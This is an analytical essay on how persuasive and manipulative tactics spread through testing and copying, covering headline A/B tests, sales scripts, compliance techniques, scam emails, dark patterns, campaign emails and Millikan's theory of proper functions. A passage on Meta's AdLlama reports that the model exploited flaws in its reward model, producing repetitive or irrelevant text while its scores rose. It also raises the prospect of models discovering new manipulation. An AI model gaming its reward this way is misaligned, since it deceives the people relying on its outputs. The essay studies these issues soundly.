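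Some evidence from outside Upworthy links the style to rewards. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X* compares tweets from two online-native outlets, Huffington Post and BuzzFeed, with tweets from USA Today and the L.A. Times. The first two used more sensational features, and tweets with more of these features received more favourites. But this is a correlation, and the more sensational tweets may have been about more exciting news.

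### When Facebook changed the metric

Upworthy depended heavily on Facebook. In 2013 Facebook's news feed favoured items that drew many clicks, and it showed a great many Upworthy stories. That November Upworthy had 80 million visitors. Facebook then gave more weight to other signals, such as comments, shares and time spent on an article. Upworthy became less visible and its business faltered. In 2016 Facebook announced that it would also demote clickbait, and Upworthy declared itself "totally on board" with the change. The following year Upworthy merged with Good Worldwide.

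Facebook controlled what the feed rewarded, so it could weaken the tactic without persuading any editor that it was wrong. Publishers can also change what they measure. Nickl and colleagues mention that the Guardian now shows a "Deeply read" list beside its "Most viewed" list.

Readers may already have been tiring of the style. Robertson and colleagues found that headlines drew fewer clicks as Upworthy aged. The odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation of the site's age, a far larger effect than that of any negative word. The researchers suggest that the style worked best while it was new. But the site's layout also changed during those two years, and its mix of visitors may have too. Even if fatigue was the cause, it may not have helped plainer headlines win, since readers may have been clicking less on all headlines.

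### What testing added

The curiosity gap is a poor example of an unplanned tactic, because Upworthy's staff knew they were teasing readers. Testing mainly refined it. Staff could write several teases, but the right amount of vagueness depends on the story and the readers, and Ye and colleagues found that people are bad at guessing which of two headlines will win.

Testing can also favour features that nobody has noticed, and negative words are the most likely example. Upworthy presented itself as a positive outlet, and its tested headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones. A single test was too small to show an editor the advantage of a negative word. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses 3,603 paired tests from the archive, and the median variant in them had 3,178 views. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a test of that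 size can reliably detect a rise in the click rate from 1.0% to about 1.7%, but detecting a 2.3% relative advantage would take about three million viewers per variant.

An advantage too small to detect can still change which headlines survive. Suppose that 40% of headlines contain a negative word, that editors always keep the better of two headlines drawn at random, and that writers then reproduce the resulting mix. If a headline with a negative word has a 54% chance of beating one without, as in the table, the share with a negative word would rise to 42% after one round and about 60% after ten, without the editors having to think about negative words.

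It is uncertain how far this happened at Upworthy. Editors sometimes overruled the results, and writers started afresh with every story. "If it bleeds, it leads" is an old newsroom saying, so some staff presumably chose negative words deliberately. The company also tried to explain why some headlines won. A former engineer told Matias and colleagues that staff constantly updated the score on the editors' dashboard to reflect "new findings and hypotheses". A negative word is not necessarily manipulative either, since "awful" may accurately describe the story.

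Publishers can now use software to look for such patterns. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt with pairs of winning and losing Upworthy headlines, from which a language model must describe the kind of reader whose clicks produced the winners, including "what draws them in". The description may be wrong, and the prompt itself wrongly places the tests on Facebook. But if the description correctly identified a weakness, and an editor who had read it kept using headlines that exploit that weakness, the tactic would then be planned.

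## Sales scripts and compliance techniques

Companies copied persuasive techniques that worked long before websites tested headlines. In 1884 the American businessman John H. Patterson bought the patent rights to the cash register, along with the firm he ran as National Cash Register (NCR). Few shopkeepers knew they wanted a cash register. Hawes reports in *History of Selling in America* (2021) that people often credit NCR with inventing modern selling. Patterson made every salesman memorize a script known as the Primer.

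Accounts of the script's origin differ. Possamai (2020), in *John Henry Patterson (NCR owner)*, attributes it to Patterson's brother-in-law, Joseph H. Crane, who called it "How I Sell National Cash Registers". The Objective Standard's *How John H. Patterson Modernized Industry* adds that Crane was the company's best salesman and gave every customer the same talk, which a stenographer took down. According to Selling Power's *John Henry Patterson* (2010), Patterson visited sales offices in 50 towns in 51 days and decided that half his salesmen were so ignorant that they put buyers off. He then collected the talks of his most successful salesmen.

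Either way, the company was copying what had sold. Copying a good salesman's talk also preserves any habits of his that make no difference to sales, and they stay in a combined script unless somebody cuts them. According to Selling Power, Patterson wrote up "every known selling point", which sounds more like adding lines than cutting them.

In one passage that Possamai quotes, the salesman suggests that a shop's daily transactions fall into five classes, such as cash sales and credit sales, and asks, "Am I right?" An asterisk marked when he should point to the part of the register he was describing. Most of this gives the shopkeeper reasons to buy. The question may also have worked by getting him to say yes, since he could hardly answer no. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) includes "repeating 'yes'" as a technique. Crane may have intended the question to work this way, or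 only as a check that the customer was following.

Patterson seems to have misunderstood the script at first. O'Reilly's *A Primer on Process* recounts that sales soared once every agent used Crane's method, and that Patterson credited Crane's exact words and their order. His other salesmen eventually showed him that the script worked because of how it organised the sale. If so, NCR profited from the script for a while without knowing why it worked, much as publishers did when they copied Upworthy.

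The rise in sales is weak evidence for the script, though, because Patterson changed so much else. *The Sales Strategy of the National Cash Register Company* (1998) describes sales territories, quotas, commissions and contests. It also describes pressure on salesmen to rid their regions of competitors, and a salesman without competitors may do well with any script. *John H. Patterson and the early sales practices of NCR* recounts that a court convicted Patterson over the company's treatment of its rivals, although he later won on appeal.

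Giving every salesman the same script also removes the variety that selection depends on. If they all say the same 450 words, nobody finds out how a different sentence would have done. Some variety probably survived at NCR, because many older salesmen resisted memorising the script. New lines could also have come from other trades, which had scripts before NCR did. Possamai thinks salesmen who had worked in those trades probably knew their scripts.

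### Cialdini among the salespeople

The best evidence that salespeople had effective techniques before psychologists explained them comes from *Influence* (1984), by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. He interviewed people who persuade others for a living, as well as police fraud officers and consumer agencies, and read the manuals salespeople use to pass techniques from one generation to the next. Most often, he joined the persuaders' organisations under a false identity. For example, he answered advertisements for trainees to sell encyclopaedias or vacuum cleaners and let the companies teach him their methods.

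Cialdini concluded that most of the techniques he saw relied on six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social validation, liking, authority and scarcity. Dolinski objects that techniques based on emotion fit this list poorly, but he agrees with Cialdini about where the techniques came from, calling them "the creations of anonymous practitioners" and saying that psychologists only rarely invent one.

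Cialdini's fieldwork is less informative about how salespeople arrived at their techniques. A trainee learns the techniques a company teaches now, but not the ones it tried and gave up. Cialdini was also looking for the most common and effective techniques, so his examples don't show how many useless ones the same companies were teaching.

Dolinski describes a cycle, which he credits to Cialdini, in which researchers notice a trick, test it, explain it and publish it, and salespeople then learn it from books and courses. Salespeople who learn a technique this way also learn the explanation for it, so evidence of unplanned tactics has to come mainly from before the research or from people who have never heard of it.

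### Foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face

With the *foot-in-the-door* technique, a person makes a small request that almost anyone would grant and later makes a much larger one. The usual explanation is that people who have helped once come to see themselves as helpful and act accordingly. For *Compliance without pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned Californian housewives and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house to list every product in it. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who got only the large request.

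In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17% of those who got no earlier request agreed. Among people who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed to the large one. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that the published figures include people who had refused the small request. Including them makes the comparison fairer, because people who accept a tiny sign may be more obliging than average.

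Nobody has since obtained an effect as large. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in which the technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, tend to find only small effects.

The *door-in-the-face* technique reverses the order. The requester first asks for something so demanding that nearly everybody refuses, then retreats to what they wanted all along. This looks like a concession, and people tend to feel they should make one in return. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. All of them refused. The researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 50% agreed. Only 17% of students agreed when the zoo trip was the sole request, and 25% did when they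 had heard the larger request described but had not been asked to do it. Dolinski notes that the technique fails if the second request is as demanding as the first, which fits the idea that people are responding to a concession.

In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated this experiment with 410 people in Cologne, and SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?* reports almost the same pattern as in 1975. But the students in the original experiment only had to agree to the request, not carry it out. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and getting people to agree, roughly the difference between 44% and 56% of people agreeing. The correlation with what people actually did was 0.052 and not statistically significant. A fundraiser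 who counts promises could easily overestimate how well the technique works.

### The low-ball and "that's not all"

With the *low-ball*, a seller gets the customer to agree to a good price and then raises it. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) gives the example of a car salesman who pretends to discover after the handshake that the dealer would lose money, and asks for $500 more. Cialdini and colleagues (1978) asked students to take part in an experiment and told one group only after they had agreed that it started at 7 a.m. Of the 34 students in this group, 18 turned up, compared with seven of the 29 who learned the time before being asked to agree.

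Burger and Caputo combined 19 published comparisons. Overall, 54% of people complied after a low-ball, compared with 33% of those who heard the full cost at once. The true advantage may be smaller, because the analysis covers only studies that appeared in journals, which are less likely to publish failures. The advantage also seems to disappear if the increase is too large. In a study by Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989), everyone ended up facing a request for $2 for a cancer charity, but some people had first agreed to a smaller amount:

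| First request | Share who gave $2 |
| --- | --- |
| $2 from the start | 26.3% |
| $1.50 | 40.5% |
| $1 | 18.9% |
| 50 cents | 10.8% |

Each group had fewer than 40 people, so luck may account for some of these differences. But when Burger and Caputo combined the five comparisons in which the cost rose by at least half, the low-ball did slightly worse than a direct request. A salesman who raised the price too much would lose customers, which could teach him to keep the increase small even if he didn't know why.

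Jerry Burger (1986) took the *"that's not all"* technique from salespeople he had watched. The seller names a price and, before the customer can reply, improves the offer. At Burger's stall, one group of customers heard at once that two packages of cookies cost 75 cents. The other group heard the price first and learned a moment later that it covered two packages. Dolinski reports that 40% of the first group and 73% of the second bought the cookies. When the seller instead cut the price from $1 to 75 cents, 73% of customers bought, compared with 44% when the price was 75 cents from the start.

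Later results were more modest. *The “that’s-not-all” compliance-gaining technique* (Lee, Moon and Feeley, 2019) combined 18 comparisons and found a correlation of 0.16, roughly the difference between 42% and 58% of people buying. Pollock and colleagues (1998) sold chocolates in two sizes. The technique raised the share of customers who bought a $1 box from 45% to 76%, but made no significant difference with a $5 box. They concluded that people think harder about expensive purchases. However, the price cut was 25 cents in both cases, a fifth of $1.25 but only about a twentieth of $5.25, so customers offered the large box may just have been unimpressed by the discount. Dolinski has watched a man in Wrocław's railway station sell sets of knives for $50 by promising a surprise gift worth $100, which is two more sets of the same knives.

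Psychologists still disagree about why some of these techniques work. Burger thought that "that's not all" relies mainly on reciprocity, as door-in-the-face does. Others suggest that the first price makes the second look cheap, or that customers respond to the form of a concession without thinking. Burger and Caputo suspect that the low-ball works partly because people feel committed to the purchase, partly because they feel committed to the seller, and partly because they worry about looking unreliable.

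Some compliance techniques are planned. A car salesman who uses the low-ball quotes a price that he intends to withdraw, and he can hardly do that routinely by accident. He can also know that customers hate to back out of a deal, which is enough to explain why he would plan the tactic. Foot-in-the-door is more likely to be unplanned. Suppose a charity collects signatures because it wants signatures, and later finds that people who signed give more generously than others. If it then sends its collectors back to the signers without asking why they give more, the tactic is unplanned.

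### What salespeople can learn by trial and error

A salesperson can discover a large effect fairly easily. Detecting a rise in sales from 40% to 73% takes about 35 customers for each version of the pitch, by the sample-size formula used earlier for A/B tests. A busy cookie stall could serve that many in an afternoon. An effect of the size Lee and colleagues found would take about 150 customers for each version, which is still feasible.

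Most individual lines in a script probably matter much less. Suppose a cash-register salesman persuades one shopkeeper in five, and a new sentence would raise his success rate from 20% to 22%. To detect the difference reliably, he would need about 6,400 calls with the sentence and 6,400 without it, or about ten years of work at five calls a day. A company could pool the results of hundreds of salesmen, but only if it recorded what each of them had said. Mail-order advertisers could detect such differences much more easily, by counting the coupons that readers sent back.

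A sales line that works can spread even if nobody notices its advantage, as a negative word in a headline can. If salesmen who happen to use the line earn a little more commission, they are more likely to stay in the job and train newcomers. This would be selection, but it would be slow, and a salesman's territory, charm and persistence would often affect sales more than any one line.

Ordinary experience is also misleading because salespeople choose whom to approach. Dolinski gives the example of a fundraiser on a crowded street who has to guess which passers-by are likely to give. In a study by Kulbat (2003), participants watched films of people walking along a pavement and judged the women more likely to donate than the men. A fundraiser who saves a favourite line for people who look generous will think the line works even if it does nothing. Randomly assigning who hears the line would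 prevent this error.

Useless and even counterproductive lines can therefore survive for a long time. Research that Dolinski reviews suggests that a fundraiser who says "please" on behalf of somebody else may raise less money than one who leaves it out. Fundraisers presumably keep saying it because it is polite. Techniques can also spread on reputation alone. Thomas Feeley, who worked on the door-in-the-face meta-analysis, told the University at Buffalo that thousands of communications specialists had used the technique assuming it was universally reliable.

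Reading a sales script is not enough to identify the useless lines, because a phrase that explains nothing can still help. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), a person asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When she had only five pages to copy, adding the empty reason "because I have to make a copy" worked as well as saying that she was in a rush. When she had 20 pages, the empty reason worked less well than the real one.

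The order of the lines can matter too. Goldman (1986) asked people to address 75 envelopes for a zoo. When he asked directly, 22% agreed. Making a small request first (foot-in-the-door) raised this to 42%, and making a huge request first (door-in-the-face) raised it to 46%. Agreement was highest, at 57%, when he made a huge request, then a tiny one, and then asked about the envelopes. Salespeople could find combinations like this by varying their routines for years, but Goldman designed his from theory, so a complicated routine that works did not necessarily develop by trial and error.

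### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

Scam emails are a harder case, because a line that looks like a mistake may be what makes them profitable. In an *advance-fee scam*, a stranger promises a share of a fortune in return for help moving it abroad, then asks the victim to pay some costs upfront. Many people have heard of such emails from Nigeria, yet 51% of the emails in one online catalogue mentioned the country, according to a passage quoted in Now I Know's *Why Do Nigerian Email Scammers Still Claim to Be From Nigeria?* The rest of the story is made up, so scammers could easily name another country.

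Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed in 2012 that an implausible story saves scammers time. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that the scam's main effort is in dealing with people who reply, not in sending emails. Some of them become suspicious after a long correspondence and never pay. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* calls these people *false positives*, by analogy with a medical test that wrongly indicates a disease. An implausible story puts most of them off before they take up any of the scammer's time.

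In a simplified version of the argument, let v be the share of repliers who eventually pay, G the gain from each of them, and C the cost of each reply that leads nowhere. The average profit per reply is

vG − (1 − v)C

which is positive only if v is greater than C / (G + C). If a victim brings in $1,000 and a wasted correspondence costs $20 of the scammer's time, at least 2% of the people who reply have to pay. Suppose a scammer sends the same number of emails with each of two stories:

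| Story | Replies | Victims who pay | Gain | Cost of wasted replies | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $19,800 | −$9,800 |
| Implausible | 100 | 8 | $8,000 | $1,840 | $6,160 |

With the implausible story, the scammer loses two victims but avoids 898 pointless exchanges. Herley also shows that when potential victims are rare, a scammer can profitably pursue only a small fraction of them. To avoid wasting time on everybody else, he has to filter so strictly that he loses most of the victims.

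Scammers don't have to understand any of this. One might mention Nigeria because he lives there, or because he copied an old email and changed the names. If he makes money he will probably carry on, and others may copy him. Scammers with more believable stories may run out of time or money and give up. But this result depends on scammers judging their emails by the money they make. A scammer who judged his by the number of replies, as a publisher judges headlines by clicks, would choose the plausible story and lose money.

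Herley's model shows that an implausible story can be profitable, but not that this is why it spread. StatsChat notes that Nigerian criminals send a fairly large share of these emails, and they may find it simplest to tell victims to send money to the country where they can collect it. CaribDirect's *Who Made That Nigerian Scam?* quotes the historian Robert Whitaker, who traces the scam to the "Spanish Prisoner" swindle of 19th-century Britain. Comparing those letters with the emails could help to test Herley's explanation. A swindler who had to write and post every letter couldn't afford to have nearly all of them ignored, so his stories should have been more believable than the emails.

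Herley's model requires only that people who reply to an implausible email are more likely to pay than people who reply to a believable one. Clever people may reply and pay because they are hopeful, in financial trouble or unaware of the scam. People often misread Herley as saying that the story selects stupid people. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* objects to that idea, citing work by the researcher Ottenheimer, who described the victims as mainly well-educated people such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers.

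The Nigerian scam is deliberate fraud, so only its filtering of people could be unplanned. Filtering is also an unusual tactic, since mentioning Nigeria drives away people who would have resisted but doesn't make anyone easier to deceive. The scammer then manipulates those who remain in ways he understands very well.

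## Tested advertisements, fundraising emails and website designs

In the early 20th century, mail-order advertisers printed a code, or "key", on their coupons. It showed which advertisement each reply came from, so they knew which advertisements were worth running again.

In *Scientific Advertising* (1923), the American copywriter Claude Hopkins describes three advertisements for a five-dollar product. The first cost 85 cents per reply. Another man submitted a version he thought was better, which cost $14.20 per reply. A third version cost 41 cents per reply over two years. At 250,000 replies a year, it saved the seller $110,000 a year compared with the first.

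Hopkins wrote that mail-order work soon taught a man how unreliable his judgment was, and that it was wrong "often nine times in ten". He had results for nearly 2,000 headlines for a single product. The text under them hardly changed, but the returns varied enormously. His comparisons were probably less exact than he claimed, since he might run 20 different advertisements in 20 magazines, and a headline could do well because of who read the magazine. The Agency Review's *Scientific Advertising* explains that he also wrote the book partly to win clients for his agency, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

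Hopkins understood many of the tactics he described. He called curiosity "one of the strongest human incentives" and used it whenever he could, for instance to sell puffed cereals as "foods shot from guns". He also describes a clearly planned tactic used by the backers of a firm that sold clothes on credit to poor young women. They put a motherly woman in charge and used her name and picture in all the advertising. Their furniture business wrote to her married customers that she had recommended them for credit, as if she were merely an acquaintance. Hopkins remarks that this was flattering and that people naturally ordered their furniture there.

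Another of Hopkins's examples is closer to an unplanned tactic. A seller was losing money on a set of books for businessmen until an expert suggested offering to print the buyer's name in gilt on each volume, which the expert had found worked before. With almost no other change, the seller sold hundreds of thousands of books. Hopkins put this down to "some peculiar kink in human psychology", so he apparently didn't know why the offer worked. It may not have been manipulative, because some people simply like to see their name on a book.

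Mead, a bicycle seller who had compared his advertisements for years, told Hopkins that he would not change a single word for $10,000. Hopkins concluded that every word and picture in a long-running mail-order advertisement was worth learning from. But if Mead compared only whole advertisements, the best one could still contain useless phrases.

Mail-order sellers had two safeguards that a publisher counting clicks lacks. Hopkins judged advertisements by their cost per customer or per dollar of sales, because some drew many worthless replies. Customers could also return nearly everything sold by mail, so a seller who misled them would often have to take the goods back. Other advertisers could learn the method from John Caples's *Tested Advertising Methods* (1932), which Mercado Negro's *Métodos Publicitarios Probados* describes as a guide to writing advertisements based on measurable results.

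### What software changed

Coupon tests were slow because an advertiser had to wait for the magazine to appear and for readers to post their coupons, which clerks then sorted and counted by hand. Deceptive Design's *The rise of deceptive patterns* points out that the method was also of little use to businesses that didn't advertise to a mass market. A website can change its layout for every second visitor, which a shop can't do with its shelves, and its owner can set up a test for free by filling in a few forms. The software reports the result in a simple sentence, so the owner doesn't have to understand the statistics.

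Firms can now test details that nobody would have paid to compare in print. Douglas Bowman, a former Google designer, complained in 2009 that a team there was testing 41 shades of blue because it could not choose between two. Large websites often run dozens of tests at once. Software makes unplanned tactics more likely because a website owner can keep a winning design without thinking about it, whereas Hopkins had to study his returns to learn anything from them.

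Deceptive designs tend to do well in A/B tests because, as Deceptive Design explains, they can trick visitors they fail to persuade. Suppose a page tries to persuade 1,000 people to take out insurance and succeeds with 100. If the page also has a pre-ticked box for the insurance, and a fifth of the other 900 people don't notice it, another 180 will buy the insurance. The test records 280 sales and doesn't distinguish the people who wanted insurance from those who missed the box. An employee who objects to the box has to argue for removing something that nearly tripled sales.

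### Dark patterns

Designs like the ticked box, which push users into choices they would not otherwise make, are called *dark patterns*. The designer Harry Brignull set up a website about them in 2010. One common example is a countdown timer on an offer that stays open after the timer reaches zero. Researchers have found such timers on 140 shopping websites.

Dark patterns have three main origins. The first is retail, where shops have long used tricks such as prices just below a round number and false closing-down sales. The second is research, begun in the 1970s, by psychologists and economists into the mental shortcuts that lead people to make predictable mistakes. Some of these researchers later proposed *nudging*, arranging choices so that people tend to choose what is good for them, for example by making organ donation the default. The third is *growth hacking*, in which start-ups combine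 design, programming and marketing to gain users quickly. In 1996, for example, Hotmail added an advertisement for itself to every email its users sent. When growth slowed at such companies, some used similar methods to get more money from their existing users.

This history suggests that many dark patterns were planned. Growth hackers could read the research on mental shortcuts, and they used A/B tests to work out the details, such as how long a timer should run to make shoppers hurry without making them panic. Whoever programs a timer to restart when it reaches zero knows that the deadline is false. Some shop owners may spread the tactic without knowing this, because software companies plan and sell dark patterns that a shop can add with a few lines of code.

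Legal cases sometimes provide direct evidence of what a company knew. The US Federal Trade Commission accused the dating service Match.com of knowingly letting fraudsters' romantic messages reach nonsubscribers, who would have to subscribe to reply. If the accusation is true, the tactic was deliberate, even if testing played a part in it.

Google once redesigned its advertisement labels, which made advertisements hard to tell from ordinary search results. It reversed the change after complaints. The new labels probably increased clicks, but the design alone doesn't show whether staff expected people to be confused.

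*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. Like some definitions of manipulation, this one excludes a confusing design that a firm kept only because it won a test.

### How well dark patterns work

Luguri and Strahilevitz offered people a plan that would supposedly protect their data and guard against identity theft. Some people saw a neutral design, and others saw mild or aggressive dark patterns. The researchers explained the deception afterwards. In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) gives these results:

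| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

The gap between the last two columns implies that about one person in eight abandoned the experiment when faced with the aggressive design. A firm that counted sign-ups among all its visitors would still have chosen that design. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a firm would need only about 70 visitors per version to detect an effect as large as the mild design's.

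Luguri and Strahilevitz infer that dark patterns have spread because firms' own unpublished tests showed that they were profitable. This is plausible, since a firm that tested such designs would almost certainly have noticed effects this large. But the experiment can't show how many firms ran the tests. Some may have copied competitors who had used a trick for years without legal trouble, as Deceptive Design also describes. People who accept a plan in an experiment also might not keep paying for it every month, so a firm that counted cancellations might have found the aggressive design less attractive.

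Dark patterns also vary in how well they work. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the cookie requests they saw while browsing. Even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding some options behind an extra click raised consent the most, while changing only the appearance had smaller effects.

A website could therefore easily end up hiding options without anyone planning it. Suppose a designer moves the "reject" button to a second screen because the first looks cluttered. More visitors consent, and the company keeps the tidier version without asking why.

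### Campaign emails

Political campaigns in the United States test their emails intensively. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign raised about $500 million by email, according to WFSU's *Bill Wants to Meet You* (2015), and later campaigns adopted its methods. Michigan Public (2015) reports that Hillary Clinton's campaign used 50 different subject lines to ask supporters for money in November 2015 alone.

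*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) examines more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 campaigns and organisations sent during the 2020 election cycle. The researchers looked for six tactics that push people to open an email. Three deceive people through how the email appears in the inbox, for example by making a new message look like part of an existing conversation. The median active sender used these in 5% of its emails. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, exploit curiosity or put pressure on people without directly deceiving them, and the median active sender used them in 37% of its emails.

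The researchers also collected emails at different locations in the United States, and showed from these that senders were refining the tactics through A/B tests. This is better evidence of selection than we have for most dark patterns, because it links the tactics to tests by the organisations that used them. It doesn't show how much of the 37% is due to testing, though. Campaigns may have used clickbait from the start, or copied it from other campaigns.

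The deceptive tactics are probably planned, since anyone who puts "Re:" in front of the first message to a stranger knows that it isn't a reply. Blue State, an agency that works on fundraising, says of manipulative subject lines with false deadlines or prefixes like this, "Often, that's by design." It is less clear whether the clickbait was planned. Some writers no doubt understood exactly how it worked, but others may have kept a vague subject line only because it raised more money.

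Campaigns measure some of the harm. Obama's staff counted how many people unsubscribed after each version of an email, as well as how many opened it and acted on it, according to Michigan Public. Unsubscribing is a better warning sign than anything in Upworthy's headline tests, but the count leaves out people who stay on the list and stop trusting political emails. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* documents senders sharing people's addresses in breach of their own privacy policies, so people can receive misleading emails from organisations they never signed up to. A campaign also has less reason than a shop to protect its reputation, because it closes after the election.

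### Advertisements written by a trained model

In all these cases people wrote the variants, and tests or sales determined which ones were kept. Meta has since used the results of past advertisements to train a language model that writes new ones. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama. When an advertiser types in some text, AdLlama suggests other versions. The advertiser can choose or edit up to five, and Facebook's software then favours the ones that perform best.

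To train AdLlama, the researchers first built a *reward model*, a separate model that scores advertisements. They gave it about seven million pairs of advertisements that people had written. The two advertisements in a pair had the same picture and target audience but different text, and the reward model learned which had drawn the higher click rate. If two texts have scores r₁ and r₂, it estimates the probability that the first will do better as

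P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% probability of winning, and a one-point lead raises a text's probability to 73%. On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time. That is only a little better than guessing, partly because the results of many close contests are due to luck.

The researchers then had the language model write advertisements and adjusted it to make high-scoring texts more likely. They trained it to maximise, on average,

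score − β × drift − α × length

Here drift measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. The length penalty was necessary because the model tended to write too much.

In a ten-week test in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained only to imitate selected examples. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Given the margin of error, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which suggests that they liked what it wrote.

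Hopkins tried to count sales with his coupons, but Meta chose clicks as the goal for AdLlama and didn't specify which wordings it should use. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are only a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to measure as precisely. They compared clicks, views and the numbers of advertisements and versions, so their results can't show whether AdLlama did better by describing products more clearly or by exaggerating.

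After a certain point in training, AdLlama's scores kept rising while its text became repetitive or irrelevant, because it was exploiting flaws in the reward model. Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose an earlier version. Those checks might not catch a fluent but misleading advertisement. The second reward model had also been trained on clicks, so it would probably give misleading text a high score if that text attracted clicks.

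The advertiser has to approve every text before Facebook shows it, so some tactics can't be unplanned. For example, a shopkeeper who approves the words "almost sold out" knows whether his shelves are full. But he and Meta's engineers may not notice if AdLlama slightly favours alarming words. That preference would then be an unplanned tactic if it worked by exploiting people's fears.

Meta trained AdLlama only on the results of past advertisements and didn't retrain it on the results of those AdLlama wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeated retraining of this kind, so that a future model could try formats that don't appear in the historical data and learn from how people respond. Such a model could discover a way of influencing people that no copywriter had thought of.

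## Whether copied and tested tactics have functions of their own

We can naturally explain what a planned tactic is for by citing the planner's intention. A tactic that spread through testing and copying without a planner may also have a purpose. Ruth Millikan's theory of *proper functions* explains how hearts can be for pumping blood even though nobody planned them. Millikan also applies the theory to words, customs, tools and learned behaviour, so it may extend to headline forms and sales scripts.

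### Direct and derived functions

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, describes two ways of having a proper function. Roughly, an item has a *direct* proper function F if it meets three conditions:

- It is a reproduction of earlier items, for example a copy or a copy of a copy.
- Those earlier items actually did F, partly because of features that it shares with them through the copying.
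- It exists because they did F.

Origgi and Sperber note in *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language* that a heart pumps blood, makes a noise and adds to the body's weight. Pumping is its only direct function, because only pumping helped earlier animals leave descendants with hearts.

Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, adds that items with the relevant feature must have done better than rivals without it, and that the effect must be the reason. Otherwise every stage of a repeating cycle would have a function. For example, rain fills the sea, water evaporates from the sea, and more rain falls, so today's rain exists partly because of what earlier rain did. Rain fails Millikan's condition because no rival kind of rain lost out to it.

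An item has a *derived* proper function F if it meets a different set of conditions:

- Some device produced it. The device can be part of an animal.
- The device itself has F as a proper function.
- In the circumstances, the device normally achieves F by producing an item like this one.

Millikan's standard example is the chameleon. A mechanism in its skin rearranges the pigment to match whatever the animal is sitting on, which hides it from predators. Matching the background is the mechanism's direct function because earlier mechanisms helped chameleons survive by doing this. On a brown branch, the mechanism turns the chameleon's skin brown, and the brown pattern has the derived function of hiding this chameleon on this branch, even if no chameleon has ever looked exactly like this before. If the chameleon moves to a green leaf, its skin no longer has the function of being brown.

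On Millikan's theory, human plans work in a similar way. People have an evolved capacity to form intentions and carry them out, and the things they make for a purpose get derived functions from that purpose. A headline written to attract clicks therefore has the derived function of attracting clicks before anyone has read or copied it. Planned tactics ordinarily get their purposes this way. Any purpose that an unplanned tactic has beyond what its writer wanted must have another source, and a direct function is the obvious candidate.

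"Proper" here comes from the Latin word for "one's own" and implies no approval. A pickpocket's trick can have a proper function.

### Effects, uses and causal roles

A function is only one of the many things an item does. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, mentions a steel belt buckle that saves its wearer from a bullet. Stopping bullets is a lucky effect, because people don't make buckles for that reason. A user's purpose can also differ from the function. In Origgi and Sperber's example, a hammer used as a paperweight still has the function of driving nails, since people keep making hammers because earlier ones drove nails. Similarly, a shopper might use the countdown timer on a shopping website to time a boiling egg, but the shop didn't install it for that purpose.

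*Causal roles* are easier to confuse with functions. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines a part's function as its contribution to something a larger system can do. In the water cycle, for instance, clouds have the role of producing rain. As Millikan points out, this isn't a purpose, and a cloud that drifts away without raining has not gone wrong. A part's role also depends on what an investigator wants to explain. The parts of a washing machine help to clean clothes, but they also help to warm the room and may help to rattle nearby dishes.

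The bug that worsened Bing's search results had a causal role, because it contributed to advertising revenue. But nobody introduced, kept or copied it for that effect, so it had no proper function. Eaton describes a similar case, borrowed from the philosopher Larry Wright. A small nut works loose in an engine and happens to land where it corrects a badly adjusted valve. The nut helps the engine run, but adjusting the valve is not what the nut is for.

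For some purposes, a design's causal role matters more than its proper function. A regulator who wants to know whether a web page confuses shoppers can test the page as it is today and ignore its history. The proper function instead explains why the page contains the design.

### Failing at a function

A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and a badly made can opener may never open a can. On Millikan's theory, both still have their functions, because an item's function comes from its history, not its current abilities. She considers this the theory's main advantage. On Cummins's account, a part that contributes nothing to a system has no function in it, so it can't be failing to perform one.

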